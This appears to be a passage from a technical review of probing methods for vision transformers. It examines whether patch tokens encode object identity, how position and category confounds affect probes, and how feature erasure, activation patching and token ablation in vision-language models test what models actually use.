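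To test whether the signal matters, they isolated the part of each token that the probe uses at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then trained new segmentation heads on the altered tokens. Overlap with the true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. But if the probe partly relies on position and category, the shuffle scrambles those too, and either could explain the drop. In the opposite experiment, they moved each patch towards the average of its object, and overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%. That edit uses the true outlines, so it gives the segmentation head part of the answer.

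### How nearness and category give the answer away

The linear probe was bound to fail. Take two patches on a mug, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and two on a kettle, $k_1$ and $k_2$. Whatever score $g$ the probe gives each patch,

$$[g(m_1)+g(m_2)]+[g(k_1)+g(k_2)]=[g(m_1)+g(k_1)]+[g(m_2)+g(k_2)].$$

It therefore cannot score both same-object pairs above both mixed pairs. The same limitation applies to "same category" and "same corner of the image", so the quadratic probe's advantage is no evidence that the tokens encode objects rather than category or position.

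A quadratic probe can compute nearness directly. If patch $i$ lies in row $r_i$ and column $c_i$, the squared distance $d^2$ between patches $i$ and $j$ satisfies

$$-d^2=2r_ir_j+2c_ic_j-(r_i^2+c_i^2)\cdot 1-1\cdot(r_j^2+c_j^2).$$

Every term is the product of one number from each token. If the tokens contain the row, the column, the sum of their squares and a constant, some choice of weights produces exactly this score. Even an approximation would help, because two random patches of one object are usually close together.

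In an appendix, Li and colleagues report that a single threshold on the distance between two patches correctly predicts whether they belong to the same object 77.2% of the time. They describe this distance as the distance between embeddings, but they also say the baseline captures dataset statistics, so they may mean distance in the image. Either way, the baseline is more accurate than the trained probe on MAE.

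A probe that beats the class probe may still be using only category and nearness. Suppose that 274 of 1,000 pairs lie on one object, and that 126 of the other 726 lie on two objects of the same category, such as two chairs (apart from the 274, these numbers are invented). A perfect category detector labels all 400 same-category pairs "same" and scores 87.4%. Now suppose that the patches are far apart in 100 of the 126 two-object pairs and in 24 of the 274 same-object pairs. A probe that labels a pair "same" exactly when the patches share a category and are close together scores 95%, although it has no other information about which chair a patch belongs to.

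### Binding probability and distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained a very similar probe and measured how its output changes with distance. Half the training pairs came from the same object and half from different objects. For the measurement, Singal used only same-object pairs, kept object size within a narrow range, and averaged the probability that the probe assigned to "same".

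On COCO photographs, this *binding probability* in DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The curve fits

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c,$$

with a length scale $\lambda$ of about 5.5 patches and a floor $c$ of about 0.43. CLIP gave similar values (7.6 and 0.42). On ADE20K, the decay was nearly the same for objects of different sizes. It appeared with three types of probe, although the size of the drop in DINOv3 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe.

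Because of this decay, a probe can score well overall but still fail on distant parts of an object. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more.

Singal expects some decay with distance because neighbouring patches look alike, and considers the floor more important. On this reading, the floor is a part of binding that tracks an object's category and does not depend on distance.

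A curve for same-object pairs cannot establish this by itself. Consider a probe that knows only the distance between two patches. After balanced training, its best output is

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=\frac{f_{\text{same}}(d)}{f_{\text{same}}(d)+f_{\text{diff}}(d)},$$

where $f_{\text{same}}(d)$ and $f_{\text{diff}}(d)$ are the shares of same-object and different-object pairs at that distance. Suppose the nearest bin holds 20% of same-object pairs and 9% of different-object pairs, and the farthest bin holds 11% and 14%. The distance-only probe then outputs 0.69 and 0.44, just as the real one did, and it gives different-object pairs exactly the same values.

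The paper doesn't plot the probability that the probe assigns to different-object pairs at each distance, which is the relevant chance level for the same-object floor of 0.43. If different-object pairs receive 0.10 beyond 15 patches, the floor is good evidence that the probe links distant parts of an object, but if they also receive 0.43, the probe provides no information at that range. This comparison is needed to support Singal's claim that the floor at some layers is "far above chance".

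Singal compared different-object pairs with one another and found that the probe correctly separated two objects of the same class 12 to 13 points less often than two objects of different classes. To check whether distance caused this gap, Singal used *stratified matching*, which sorts pairs into bins by distance, measures the gap within each bin and averages the results. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching on distance, and 13.1 after matching on object size instead. Stratified matching also removed an apparent binding advantage of 8 to 10 points for partly hidden objects, which arose because those objects tended to be larger.

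A threshold on cosine similarity produced a same-class gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The trained probe's gap was larger, which Singal takes as evidence of a binding relation beyond raw similarity. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to use category, because patches of the same category usually belong to the same object. The gap is good evidence for that confound. The evidence linking the gap to the floor is weaker, because it comes from four layers per model, and in DINOv2 the floor peaked at an earlier layer than the gap.

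### Scrambling identical objects

A probe cannot use category to tell two identical objects apart. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) uses images of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart on a plain background, and trains quadratic probes to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. It tests whether the probes depend on continuity, the principle that parts of one smooth outline belong together.

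They tested the trained probes on intact images and on two kinds of *scrambled-patch control*. One rotates each blob patch by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The other shuffles a blob's patches among the positions that the blob occupies. Both break up the outline but leave each blob in the same area. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers, using the higher-scoring of the two controls:

| Encoder (base size) | Intact (%) | Scrambled (%) |
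|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| Always guessing the more common label | 50.1 | 50.1 |

Scrambling lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, so continuity probably contributes. Some of the drop may come from testing the probes on a kind of image they weren't trained on. But accuracy stayed more than 30 points above the baseline, and continuity cannot explain that remaining gap.

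Nearness could account for much of the rest. Tartaglini and Lepori placed the blobs close together so that nearness would not solve the task completely, but it still helps. Suppose two square objects of 3 by 3 patches touch side by side. Labeling a pair "same" whenever its patches are at most one column apart is correct for 54 of the 72 pairs within an object and 72 of the 81 pairs across the two, an accuracy of 82%. A baseline trained only on the two patches' rows and columns would show how much nearness contributes in the actual images.

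### Matching every offset

*Offset matching* removes nearness as a cue by keeping equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs at each offset. The *offset* between two patches is the number of rows and columns from one to the other, including the direction.

Suppose two zebras stand side by side on a grid of two rows and six columns. Zebra A covers columns 1 to 3 and zebra B covers columns 4 to 6. The table counts all pairs of patches, with the offset measured from the left patch to the right one, or from the upper to the lower if they share a column. A positive row offset means the second patch is lower than the first.

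| Offset (rows, columns) | Same zebra | Different zebras | Kept of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +1) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, +2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (+1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (+1, +1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, +2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, +2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three or more columns apart | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 36 | 12 |

A common score for such tests is the AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair, with ties counted as half. Ranking all 66 pairs by nearness gives an AUC of 0.91. Among the 24 matched pairs, every offset is equally common under both labels, so any score that depends only on the offset has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

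If pairs were matched on distance but not direction, a probe could still use patch positions to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. The patches directly above and directly beside a given patch are both one step away, but in this picture only the vertical pairs always belong to the same zebra.

Offset matching discards 42 of the 66 pairs, including all the vertical ones, so the result applies only to the offsets that remain. It also doesn't control for how close patches are to an outline. Both mixed pairs at offset (0, +1) straddle the line where the zebras meet, while the same-zebra pairs lie inside an animal. A probe that detects this boundary would do well on the pairs at this offset without identifying which zebra each patch belongs to.

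### Individuals in the attention heads

*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) matched pairs of patches on offset and took every pair from objects of the same category in the same photograph. Before matching, the distance between two patches was enough to predict whether they belonged to the same object with an AUC of 0.79 on COCO. Matching reduced this to chance.

They trained no probe. Instead they scored pairs with quantities that the encoder already computes. *Residual similarity* is the cosine similarity between two full patch tokens. The query-key score is the one that an attention head computes between two patches, averaged over both directions, and the attention weight is what the softmax makes of it. They chose the best layer and head for each measure on 102 photographs from Pascal VOC, another dataset with outlined objects, and tested it on 101 others:

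| Encoder (base size) | Residual similarity | Query-key score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.642 | 0.627 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.741 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.584 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.782 | 0.810 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.755 | 0.779 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.727 | 0.737 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.613 | 0.648 |

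Across these photographs and 1,414 more from COCO, residual similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. The best measure based on queries and keys, including the similarity between two queries or two keys, ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. Similarity between the values that the heads pass on was mostly lower, but it indicated an object's category better.

Sabri and colleagues then computed the average position that the selected heads attend to from each patch, which they call the patch's *attention address*. Patches on one animal tend to share an address even when they look different, such as a head and a leg. In DINOv2, the distance between two patches' addresses predicted whether they belonged to the same individual, with an AUC of 0.870 on the matched VOC pairs.

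Nearby patches might share an address only because attention is local. To test this, the team replaced the real attention with a pattern that depended only on distance, and the AUC fell to 0.518. It fell to 0.523 when they used attention maps from a different photograph. This second control also makes it unlikely that a regularity across photographs, such as where animals usually stand, explains the result. Neither control rules out that visible boundaries between animals contribute, but those boundaries are part of the current image and therefore a more legitimate cue.

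The team also pasted two copies of a zebra into natural backgrounds. When they moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by 1.0. Purely local attention would also give the copies separate addresses, so this test is convincing only together with the matched pairs.

Li and colleagues prove that only position encoding can distinguish identical patches in a transformer, so although position can confound this test, an encoder also needs it to tell two identical zebras apart. The controls remove the relation between the label and the offset, but the encoder can still use position to work out which patches go together in a particular photograph.

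### Why the lower scores do not refute the probe

The AUC of 0.56 for residual similarity in DINOv2 does not show that the controls removed the signal, because it can't be compared directly with the 90.2% accuracy from Li and colleagues. AUC and accuracy are on different scales, and the methods differ even more, since a trained probe can use a signal too weak to affect cosine similarity.

The query-key results actually support the quadratic probe. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the normalised tokens that enter a head, and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce its queries and keys, the averaged query-key score is

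$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_i^{\top}k_j+q_j^{\top}k_i\right)=h_i^{\top}Wh_j,\qquad W=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_Q^{\top}W_K+W_K^{\top}W_Q\right).$$

This is the quadratic probe with a matrix taken from the encoder itself, apart from bias terms, the normalisation and, in DINOv3, the rotary encoding, which also enters the score. It reached 0.74 in DINOv2 on pairs that match in both category and offset. A probe trained on enough labelled pairs should be able to find a matrix at least as good, and so score at least about 0.74.

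Trained probes have also done well under partial controls. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. One dot was always at the centre of the image, and the distances between the dots were the same for same-object and different-object pairs. A small neural network trained on the tokens at the two dots was right 89.0% of the time with DINOv2 and 91.9% with DINOv3, about as often as the human participants (90%). Object category could still have helped the network, because dots on different objects were often on different kinds of object.

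Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, tested a quadratic probe only on pairs of patches from the same category in ADE20K. Its AUC was 0.833 for DINOv2 and 0.871 for DINOv3. Restricting the category does not control for the distance between patches, so such a test needs a separate control for distance.

The most direct check on the 90.2% result would be to train the original probe on pairs that match in both category and offset, then test it on new pairs matched the same way. Matching only the test pairs would be an unfair test, because the probe would have learned during training to rely on nearness, which would then act as noise.

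### From patches to features

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Li as joint first author, assumes the patch result and instead examines whether an encoder represents which features belong together. For example, it might represent that an image contains a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle.

They define *binding information* as the information that a representation $Z$ contains about which objects are present. Here $O$ lists the objects in a scene and $F$ lists the features, without recording how they combine. Features alone can reveal something about the objects, so a stricter version subtracts what $Z$ contains about them:

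$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z).$$

Each test image showed 18 coloured shapes from a set of 64 possible combinations. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about the objects was resolved by probes on the large DINOv2 model, before and after this correction.

| Probe input and type | All binding information (%) | Beyond features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, linear | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Class token, quadratic | 44.9 | 37.9 |
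| Class token, deep network | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patch tokens, attention probe | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The correction removes almost everything the linear probe detected but little of what the other probes detected. The difference between the class token and the patch tokens is consistent with the results of Michalkiewicz and colleagues, whose foveated probes also did far better when they could select patches.

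These results don't resolve the confounds in patch pairs, because a single token that covers most of a small shape may encode its colour and form together even if the encoder doesn't link any patches.

### What survives the controls

The ranking of encoders changes most. The table compares DINOv2 with masked autoencoders across the studies. The first row uses the large models, and the other rows use base-size models.

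| Study | What the test controls | DINOv2 | MAE | Chance or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Neither distance nor category | 90.2% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| Adeli and colleagues | Distance | 89.0% | 80.7% | 50% |
| Geusen and Konukoglu | Category | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.5 |
| Tartaglini and Lepori, scrambled | Appearance and continuity | 87.2% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Sabri and colleagues, attention weight | Category and offset | 0.795 | 0.812 | 0.5 |

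Masked autoencoders match DINOv2 in three of the four later tests, which contradicts the claim that they barely bind objects, although Geusen and Konukoglu used a version trained only on COCO images. Singal found an AUC of only 0.54 for MAE, but that result is suspicious for the same reason as the 76.3%. A probe that uses only the distance between patches should do better, and *What DINO saw* found that position is easy to decode from MAE's tokens, so the probes apparently failed to find even a simple solution. The same training settings may not suit every encoder, as in the comparison of trained and random encoders by Kutluozen and colleagues.

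Some of DINOv2's 17.6-point lead over the baseline could come from patches being close together or sharing a category, and no published control measures how much. The comparison with class probes does not control for the distance between patches, so it cannot establish that the encoder distinguishes individual objects.

The evidence still supports the central claim that pretrained encoders contain information about which individual a patch belongs to. In most of the encoders tested, selected attention heads separate two animals of the same kind at the same offset, and the signal nearly disappears when the attention comes from another photograph. An untrained network also scores close to chance in a related test by Sabri and colleagues (0.52 on VOC), so the architecture alone does not produce the signal. The evidence is weakest for the supervised encoder and the original DINO, which stayed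 below 0.65.

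## Removing a source from the features and checking whether the model uses it

If a probe can predict "mug" well above chance from a blank image or from patch coordinates alone, position may account for part of the mug probe's score. The researcher can remove position from the tokens, retrain the probe and see whether it still works. Finding out whether the model itself uses position takes a separate test, in which the researcher changes tokens while the model runs and measures the effect on its output.

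### Subtracting the mean at each position

The simplest way to remove position is to average the tokens at each grid position over many photographs and subtract that average. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* writes the token at position $i$ in photograph $n$ as

$$x_i^{(n)}=\mu+p_i+c_i^{(n)},\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^{(n)}-\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all positions and photographs, $p_i$ is the positional part, and $c_i^{(n)}$ is the remainder, which the paper treats as content.

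Suppose each token has only two numbers. The first encodes the patch's height in the frame, with 5 at the top and 1 at the bottom. The second is 1 if the patch shows sky and 0 otherwise. If 90% of top patches and 10% of bottom patches show sky, the average token is (5, 0.9) at the top and (1, 0.1) at the bottom.

| Patch | Token | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Top, sky | (5, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
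| Top, no sky | (5, 0) | (0, −0.9) |
| Bottom, sky | (1, 1) | (0, 0.9) |
| Bottom, no sky | (1, 0) | (0, −0.1) |

The subtraction removes the first number, as intended, but it also makes the second less useful for detecting sky, because sky is more common at the top. Most sky patches now differ from most other patches by 0.2 in the second number, instead of 1. If that number also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best threshold on it detects sky 99% of the time before the subtraction and 72% afterwards. A researcher could mistake this drop for evidence that the sky detector relied on position, when it used only the second number.

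Taking the means from photographs with shuffled patches would avoid this problem, because shuffling breaks the link between content and position. However, tokens may encode position somewhat differently in such unusual images.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* tested the subtraction with its exact-position probe. On DINOv2's original tokens, the probe's accuracy fell from nearly 100% in early layers to about 20% in the deepest. On what remained after the subtraction, accuracy was at chance, about 0.4%, in every layer, even with 1.28 million training tokens.

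The probe's drop to chance was almost inevitable. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from features, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant prediction if every class has the same mean, and that the converse also holds. A linear probe's average output for a class depends only on the class's mean token, and under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing the outputs for a class with their average cannot raise the loss. So if all the means are equal, no linear probe can do better than one that gives the same output for every token. Subtracting the mean at each position makes the means equal, exactly so on the photographs used to compute them. The probe's result confirms that the subtraction equalized the means, but doesn't establish that the remainders contain no information about position.

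In the sky example, a nonlinear probe can still tell top from bottom every time, because the four values of the second number are all different after the subtraction. Logistic regression cannot, since its best weight is zero, but a threshold at zero, also a linear rule, would be right 90% of the time. The theorem allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that MLPs may recover a concept after linear erasure and that a linear score may still rank the classes better than chance. After any removal, the researcher should therefore test for position again with an MLP, even if the main study uses a linear probe.

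Removing position can still change a study's conclusions. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition*, subtracting position made DINOv2's tokens in early and late layers much less similar, so part of their apparent stability across layers came from a persistent position signal. The supervised encoder showed no such change.

### Principal components that ignore the picture

Photographs alone can't reveal whether the top of the grid is distinctive because of position encoding or because of sky. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, address this by comparing photographs with synthetic images made of noise and smooth gradients. Their method, SOAP, starts from the principal components of an encoder's patch tokens, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the tokens vary along them. For each component and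 grid position, the team measured how often the response was positive in ImageNet photographs ($P$) and in 50,000 synthetic images ($Q$). At one position, the *semantic invariance score* is

$$s=\frac{2\,[PQ+(1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}.$$

A component that is positive 90% of the time on the left and 10% on the right, in both photographs and noise, scores 0.91. A sky component that is positive for 90% of the top patches in photographs but only half of those in noise scores 0.62 there, so SOAP is less likely than mean subtraction to remove it. A component that is positive half the time everywhere has no positional pattern but still scores 0.71, slightly below the team's cutoff of 0.75.

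All six encoders whose training involved predicting masked patches had at least two components above the cutoff, and the top two encoded left–right and top–bottom position. DINO and a supervised encoder, which never predicted masked patches, had none. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the problem does not meaningfully occur in such models, because *What DINO saw* recovered position from DINO's last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.71 on micrographs. Position can be easy for a probe to decode without dominating any principal component, and SOAP then leaves it in place.

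SOAP then shrinks the high-scoring components:

$$\hat{x}=(I-VWV^{\top})\,x,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the components and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of weights. The weight is roughly the component's score if it is above the cutoff and near zero otherwise. The table gives the overlap with the true regions (%) in two tests that involve no further training. One groups similar patches to find a photograph's main object, and the other labels each patch of a scene by its most similar labelled patches.

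| Encoder | Main object, before | Main object, after | Scene regions, before | Scene regions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| DINOv3 | 29.1 | 33.7 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| iBOT | 56.2 | 60.2 | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| CAPI | 66.1 | 78.1 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 71.1 | 72.1 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| I-JEPA | 28.0 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 21.3 |

Position clearly interfered with grouping patches by similarity but made little difference to labelling them. Removing it improved image classification from the most similar patches by at most 1.3 points. On another dataset for finding the main object, removing it raised the overlap but lowered pixel accuracy by about three points for DINOv2 and four for iBOT.

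Shrinking a component changes how similar tokens are, which affects both tests, but a linear probe can undo the change. If a component has a weight of 0.9, a tenth of its response remains, and the probe can multiply it by ten. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues avoided trained classifiers because such classifiers can adapt and hide the problem. To use SOAP as a control for a linear probe, a researcher would have to delete the suspect components by setting their weights to exactly 1.

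### Erasing position or conditioning on it

*LEACE* derives the smallest change to the features, in mean squared distance, that stops every linear probe from beating a constant prediction:

$$r(x)=x-M^{+}\,\Pi\,M\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $M$ rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated, $\Pi$ projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and $M^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Mean subtraction requires each token's position, whereas LEACE applies the same map to every token. However, LEACE deletes whole directions, along with any other content they carry. Erasing exact position on a 14-by-14 grid can remove up to 195 of 768 directions. In the small DINOv2, with 256 positions and 384 features, it can remove up to 255, or about two thirds. Erasing only the row and column numbers removes at most two directions but leaves other positional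 patterns, such as distance from the centre.

Any large deletion can lower a probe's accuracy, so the researcher should also delete, as a control, the same number of other directions with similar variance. If the mug probe loses as much accuracy in the control, its drop after erasing position is not evidence that it used position.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses SPLINCE, an eraser that preserves the features' covariance with the task label. It would keep evidence for "mug" that correlates with position. In an audit, though, part of that covariance may be the leakage the researcher wants to remove.

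Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing leaves the features intact. With the coordinates $B$ as the baseline, the gain is how much better a probe does when it also receives the pooled tokens.

In the sky example, knowing whether a patch is at the top or bottom reduces the uncertainty about whether it shows sky from one bit to 0.47 bits. Without the random variation, the second number removes the rest, so the gain is 0.47 bits. Conditioning thus counts the tokens' ability to detect sky where position predicts it wrongly, and unlike subtraction, it doesn't weaken the sky signal.

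As in the coordinates-only baseline, a one-hot vector for the exact position is safer than the row and column alone. With only the row and column, tokens that encode nothing but position could still improve the probe's performance, and that gain would look like evidence that they encode content. Conditioning on coordinates also does not control for background cues or broadcast information, both of which can contribute to the gain.

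For a continuous target, such as the depth of a patch in an indoor photograph, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the gain in $R^2$ and divides it by the room left for improvement:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{[B;x]}-R^2_B}{R^2_{\max}-R^2_B}.$$

Suppose the coordinates alone explain 50% of the variance in depth, coordinates and tokens together explain 80%, and the image determines 90%. The tokens then add 30 of the 40 percentage points available beyond the coordinates, so $U$ is 0.75. The weakness of $U$ is that it depends on the ceiling, here 90%, which researchers can rarely know exactly for natural photographs.

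### Where a counting model holds the count

A probe that passes all these controls may still detect information that the model doesn't use. *Activation patching* tests directly whether the model uses it. The experimenter runs the model on a source image and a target image, replaces some of the target's tokens at one layer with the source's, and runs the remaining layers. If the output moves towards the source's output, the replaced tokens affect the output.

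Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a 12-layer vision transformer fine-tuned to count black shapes. The shapes were squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three. The dataset had 100 images for each count from 1 to 10. They held out a quarter for testing, and the model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

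For the probes, they drew one object token, one background token and the class token from each image and predicted the count. For patching, they used pairs of images in which one contained a square and a rectangle and the other contained only the square, in the same place. They measured how each swap between the images changed the model's preference for "2" over "1".

In early layers, all the probes did poorly. Moving B's tokens into the image without B changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and replacing B's tokens with the empty tokens from the same place in the other image changed it from 2 to 1. Swapping tokens in these layers is nearly the same as swapping pixels. Neither swap worked in later layers.

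In the middle layers, swapping in A's token from the two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1, even though A looks the same in both images. Probes on object tokens were improving in these layers but still imprecise. A probe on the class token read the count correctly more than 90% of the time, yet swapping that token had no effect on the answer.

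In the final layers, the count was easy to decode from both object and background tokens, with over 90% accuracy on object tokens. Swapping object tokens no longer had an effect, but swapping the class token now transferred the source's count.

| Layers | Object token, probe | Object token, patching | Class token, probe | Class token, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | Adds or removes object B | Poor | No effect |
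| Middle | Improving, imprecise | Object A transfers the count | Over 90% | No effect |
| Final | Over 90% | No effect | High | Transfers the count |

Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, but patching did not always transfer the exact count. With a rectangle and two squares in the source and only the rectangle in the target, swapping the rectangle's tokens in layers 7 and 8 raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. With a rectangle and three squares in the source, the same swap also gave 2. Adding one square's token to the swap gave 3 in layers 6 and 7 before the effect faded.

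They conclude that decodability and causal influence are different properties. The class token in the middle layers is good evidence for half of that claim, that information can be decodable without affecting the answer. A probe can read the count there, but changing it doesn't change the answer, probably because later layers gather the count again from the patch tokens. If so, the middle-layer class token might still contribute to the answer while the unpatched object tokens override it. Swapping both together and comparing the result with swapping the object tokens alone would test this.

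The evidence for influence without decodability is weaker. The probe had to choose among ten counts, whereas patching measured the preference between two. A probe could separate one object from two very well using a token and still have poor accuracy over ten counts, so the right comparison is a probe trained only on the two counts in each pair. The lack of influence in the last layer is also partly due to the architecture. The classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens output by the last layer cannot affect the answer, whatever they contain.

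### What a swapped token brings with it

Object A had the same pixels and position in both images, so its middle-layer tokens could differ only because attention had brought in information about B. Swapping the token of A therefore moved broadcast information about B. Someone who knew only that the swap changed the count might have concluded that the token represented A.

The same problem affects any intervention on object patches. With the informal sum $x_i\approx c_i+e_i+p_i$, replacing a target token at position $i$ with a source token from position $j$ changes it by

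$$x'_j-x_i\approx(c'_j-c_i)+(e'_j-e_i)+(p'_j-p_i),$$

where primes mark the source image. The content, the information from elsewhere and the position all change together, and any of them could move the output. A matched intervention keeps some of these terms equal:

| Same in source and target | What the swap can still change |
|---|---|
| Position | Content and broadcast information |
| Position and the object itself | Broadcast information |
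| Position and all pixels outside the object | The object's content and its effects on attention |
| The object's appearance, with position reversed | Position and broadcast information |

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, gave three vision-language models pairs of scatter plots and kept position equal by swapping vision-encoder tokens at the same rows and columns. Before the first attention step, swapping the patches that contained data points always transferred the source image's answer, because the two images were otherwise identical. In deeper layers, this swap generally worked less well, while the effect of swapping all the other tokens stayed the same or grew. Swapping the whole layer worked better than either.

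The team interprets the last result as a sign that the answer depends on an interaction between the two groups of tokens, but redundant copies of the answer would produce the same result. If both groups carry the answer, swapping only one leaves the model with two conflicting answers, and swapping both removes the conflict.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* kept colour the same and changed only the information about order. Its images show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on one side of another. The experimenters replaced the left square's tokens with the right square's tokens from a second image, and vice versa. They chose the second image so that every square kept its colour. Swapping the squares' tokens alone did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the surrounding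 strips of background did, both at the input to the language model and in most of its layers.

This is strong evidence that the model uses order information outside the objects, though the two swaps differ greatly in size. In the main model, each square covers four of 144 tokens and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, swapping them replaces 96 tokens, while swapping the squares replaces eight. Swapping only the background parts of the strips would show whether the squares' tokens contribute anything.

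The same study also removed order from the visual tokens. It replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Every square's tokens then encoded the same position and nothing about its neighbours. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, because the language model reconstructed the order from the sequence of tokens. A model can therefore get the same information from a second source, so an unchanged answer after an intervention doesn't prove that the model didn't use the source that was removed.

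Such exact replacements are hard to make in photographs, so the experimenters strengthened the order signal in all visual tokens. This corrected 40% of one model's errors about spatial relations and 54% of another's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. The models can therefore use the signal, but because the change applied to every token, the experiment does not show which tokens they normally get it from.

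### Removing object tokens from vision-language models

Other studies ablate tokens instead of swapping them. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced visual tokens at the input to LLaVA's language model with an average token and counted how many correct identifications became wrong. When they asked the model whether an object was present, replacing the object's tokens and one ring of neighbours (33 tokens on average) caused errors in 51% of cases, while replacing 40 random tokens caused none. In open-ended descriptions, the figures were 72% and 2%.

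Filtering out objects that the model still reported after noise covered them left 4,318 photographs. But every LLaVA figure for object tokens in these two tests is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests the results come from only 39 images. A smaller version of the model showed the same pattern, and its percentages do not fit such a small sample, so the direction of the effect is probably reliable.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a similar test on three models in 2026. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model named correctly:

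| Tokens replaced | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Random 16% | 56.4 | 63.9 | 83.0 |
| High-norm tokens | 59.5 | 65.0 | 83.4 |
| Object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object and one ring | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Object and two rings | 10.6 | 12.5 | 20.7 |

Removing the object's own tokens has a far greater effect than removing a larger number of random ones. *GeoLLaVA-8K* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction for aerial and satellite images. Removing high-norm tokens hardly affects object naming, although in DINOv2 a summary of the whole image can be recovered from them with probes. The encoders differ, but the contrast is another reason not to infer from a probe's accuracy that a model uses the information.

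The models keep between a third and a half of their original accuracy without the object's tokens. Some of this probably comes from broadcast information, and the further drop after removing one ring of neighbouring tokens suggests that much of that information lies close to the object. Context should contribute little, because the team selected photographs in which the models named the object but could no longer name it once it was painted out. However, the models should then have scored 100% with no tokens replaced, and they did not. The selection may have used an easier question, so context could still explain part of the remaining accuracy.

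Neither study used a fully matched control. Random tokens are scattered, while an object's tokens form a block, so removing a background block of the same shape would be a better comparison. The replacement token was also the same everywhere, which erased position along with content. This matters most when the model has to give the object's location. On that task, removing the object's tokens reduced the smaller LLaVA model's accuracy from 35% to 6%. Replacing each token with the average for its position would remove the content but keep the position.

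Another experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues separates a token's content from its place in the sequence. They copied random tokens from inside an object into the ring around it, and the model's predicted box grew to match. The copies still carried any position information the vision encoder had given them inside the object, so the model evidently relied on their new positions in the sequence.

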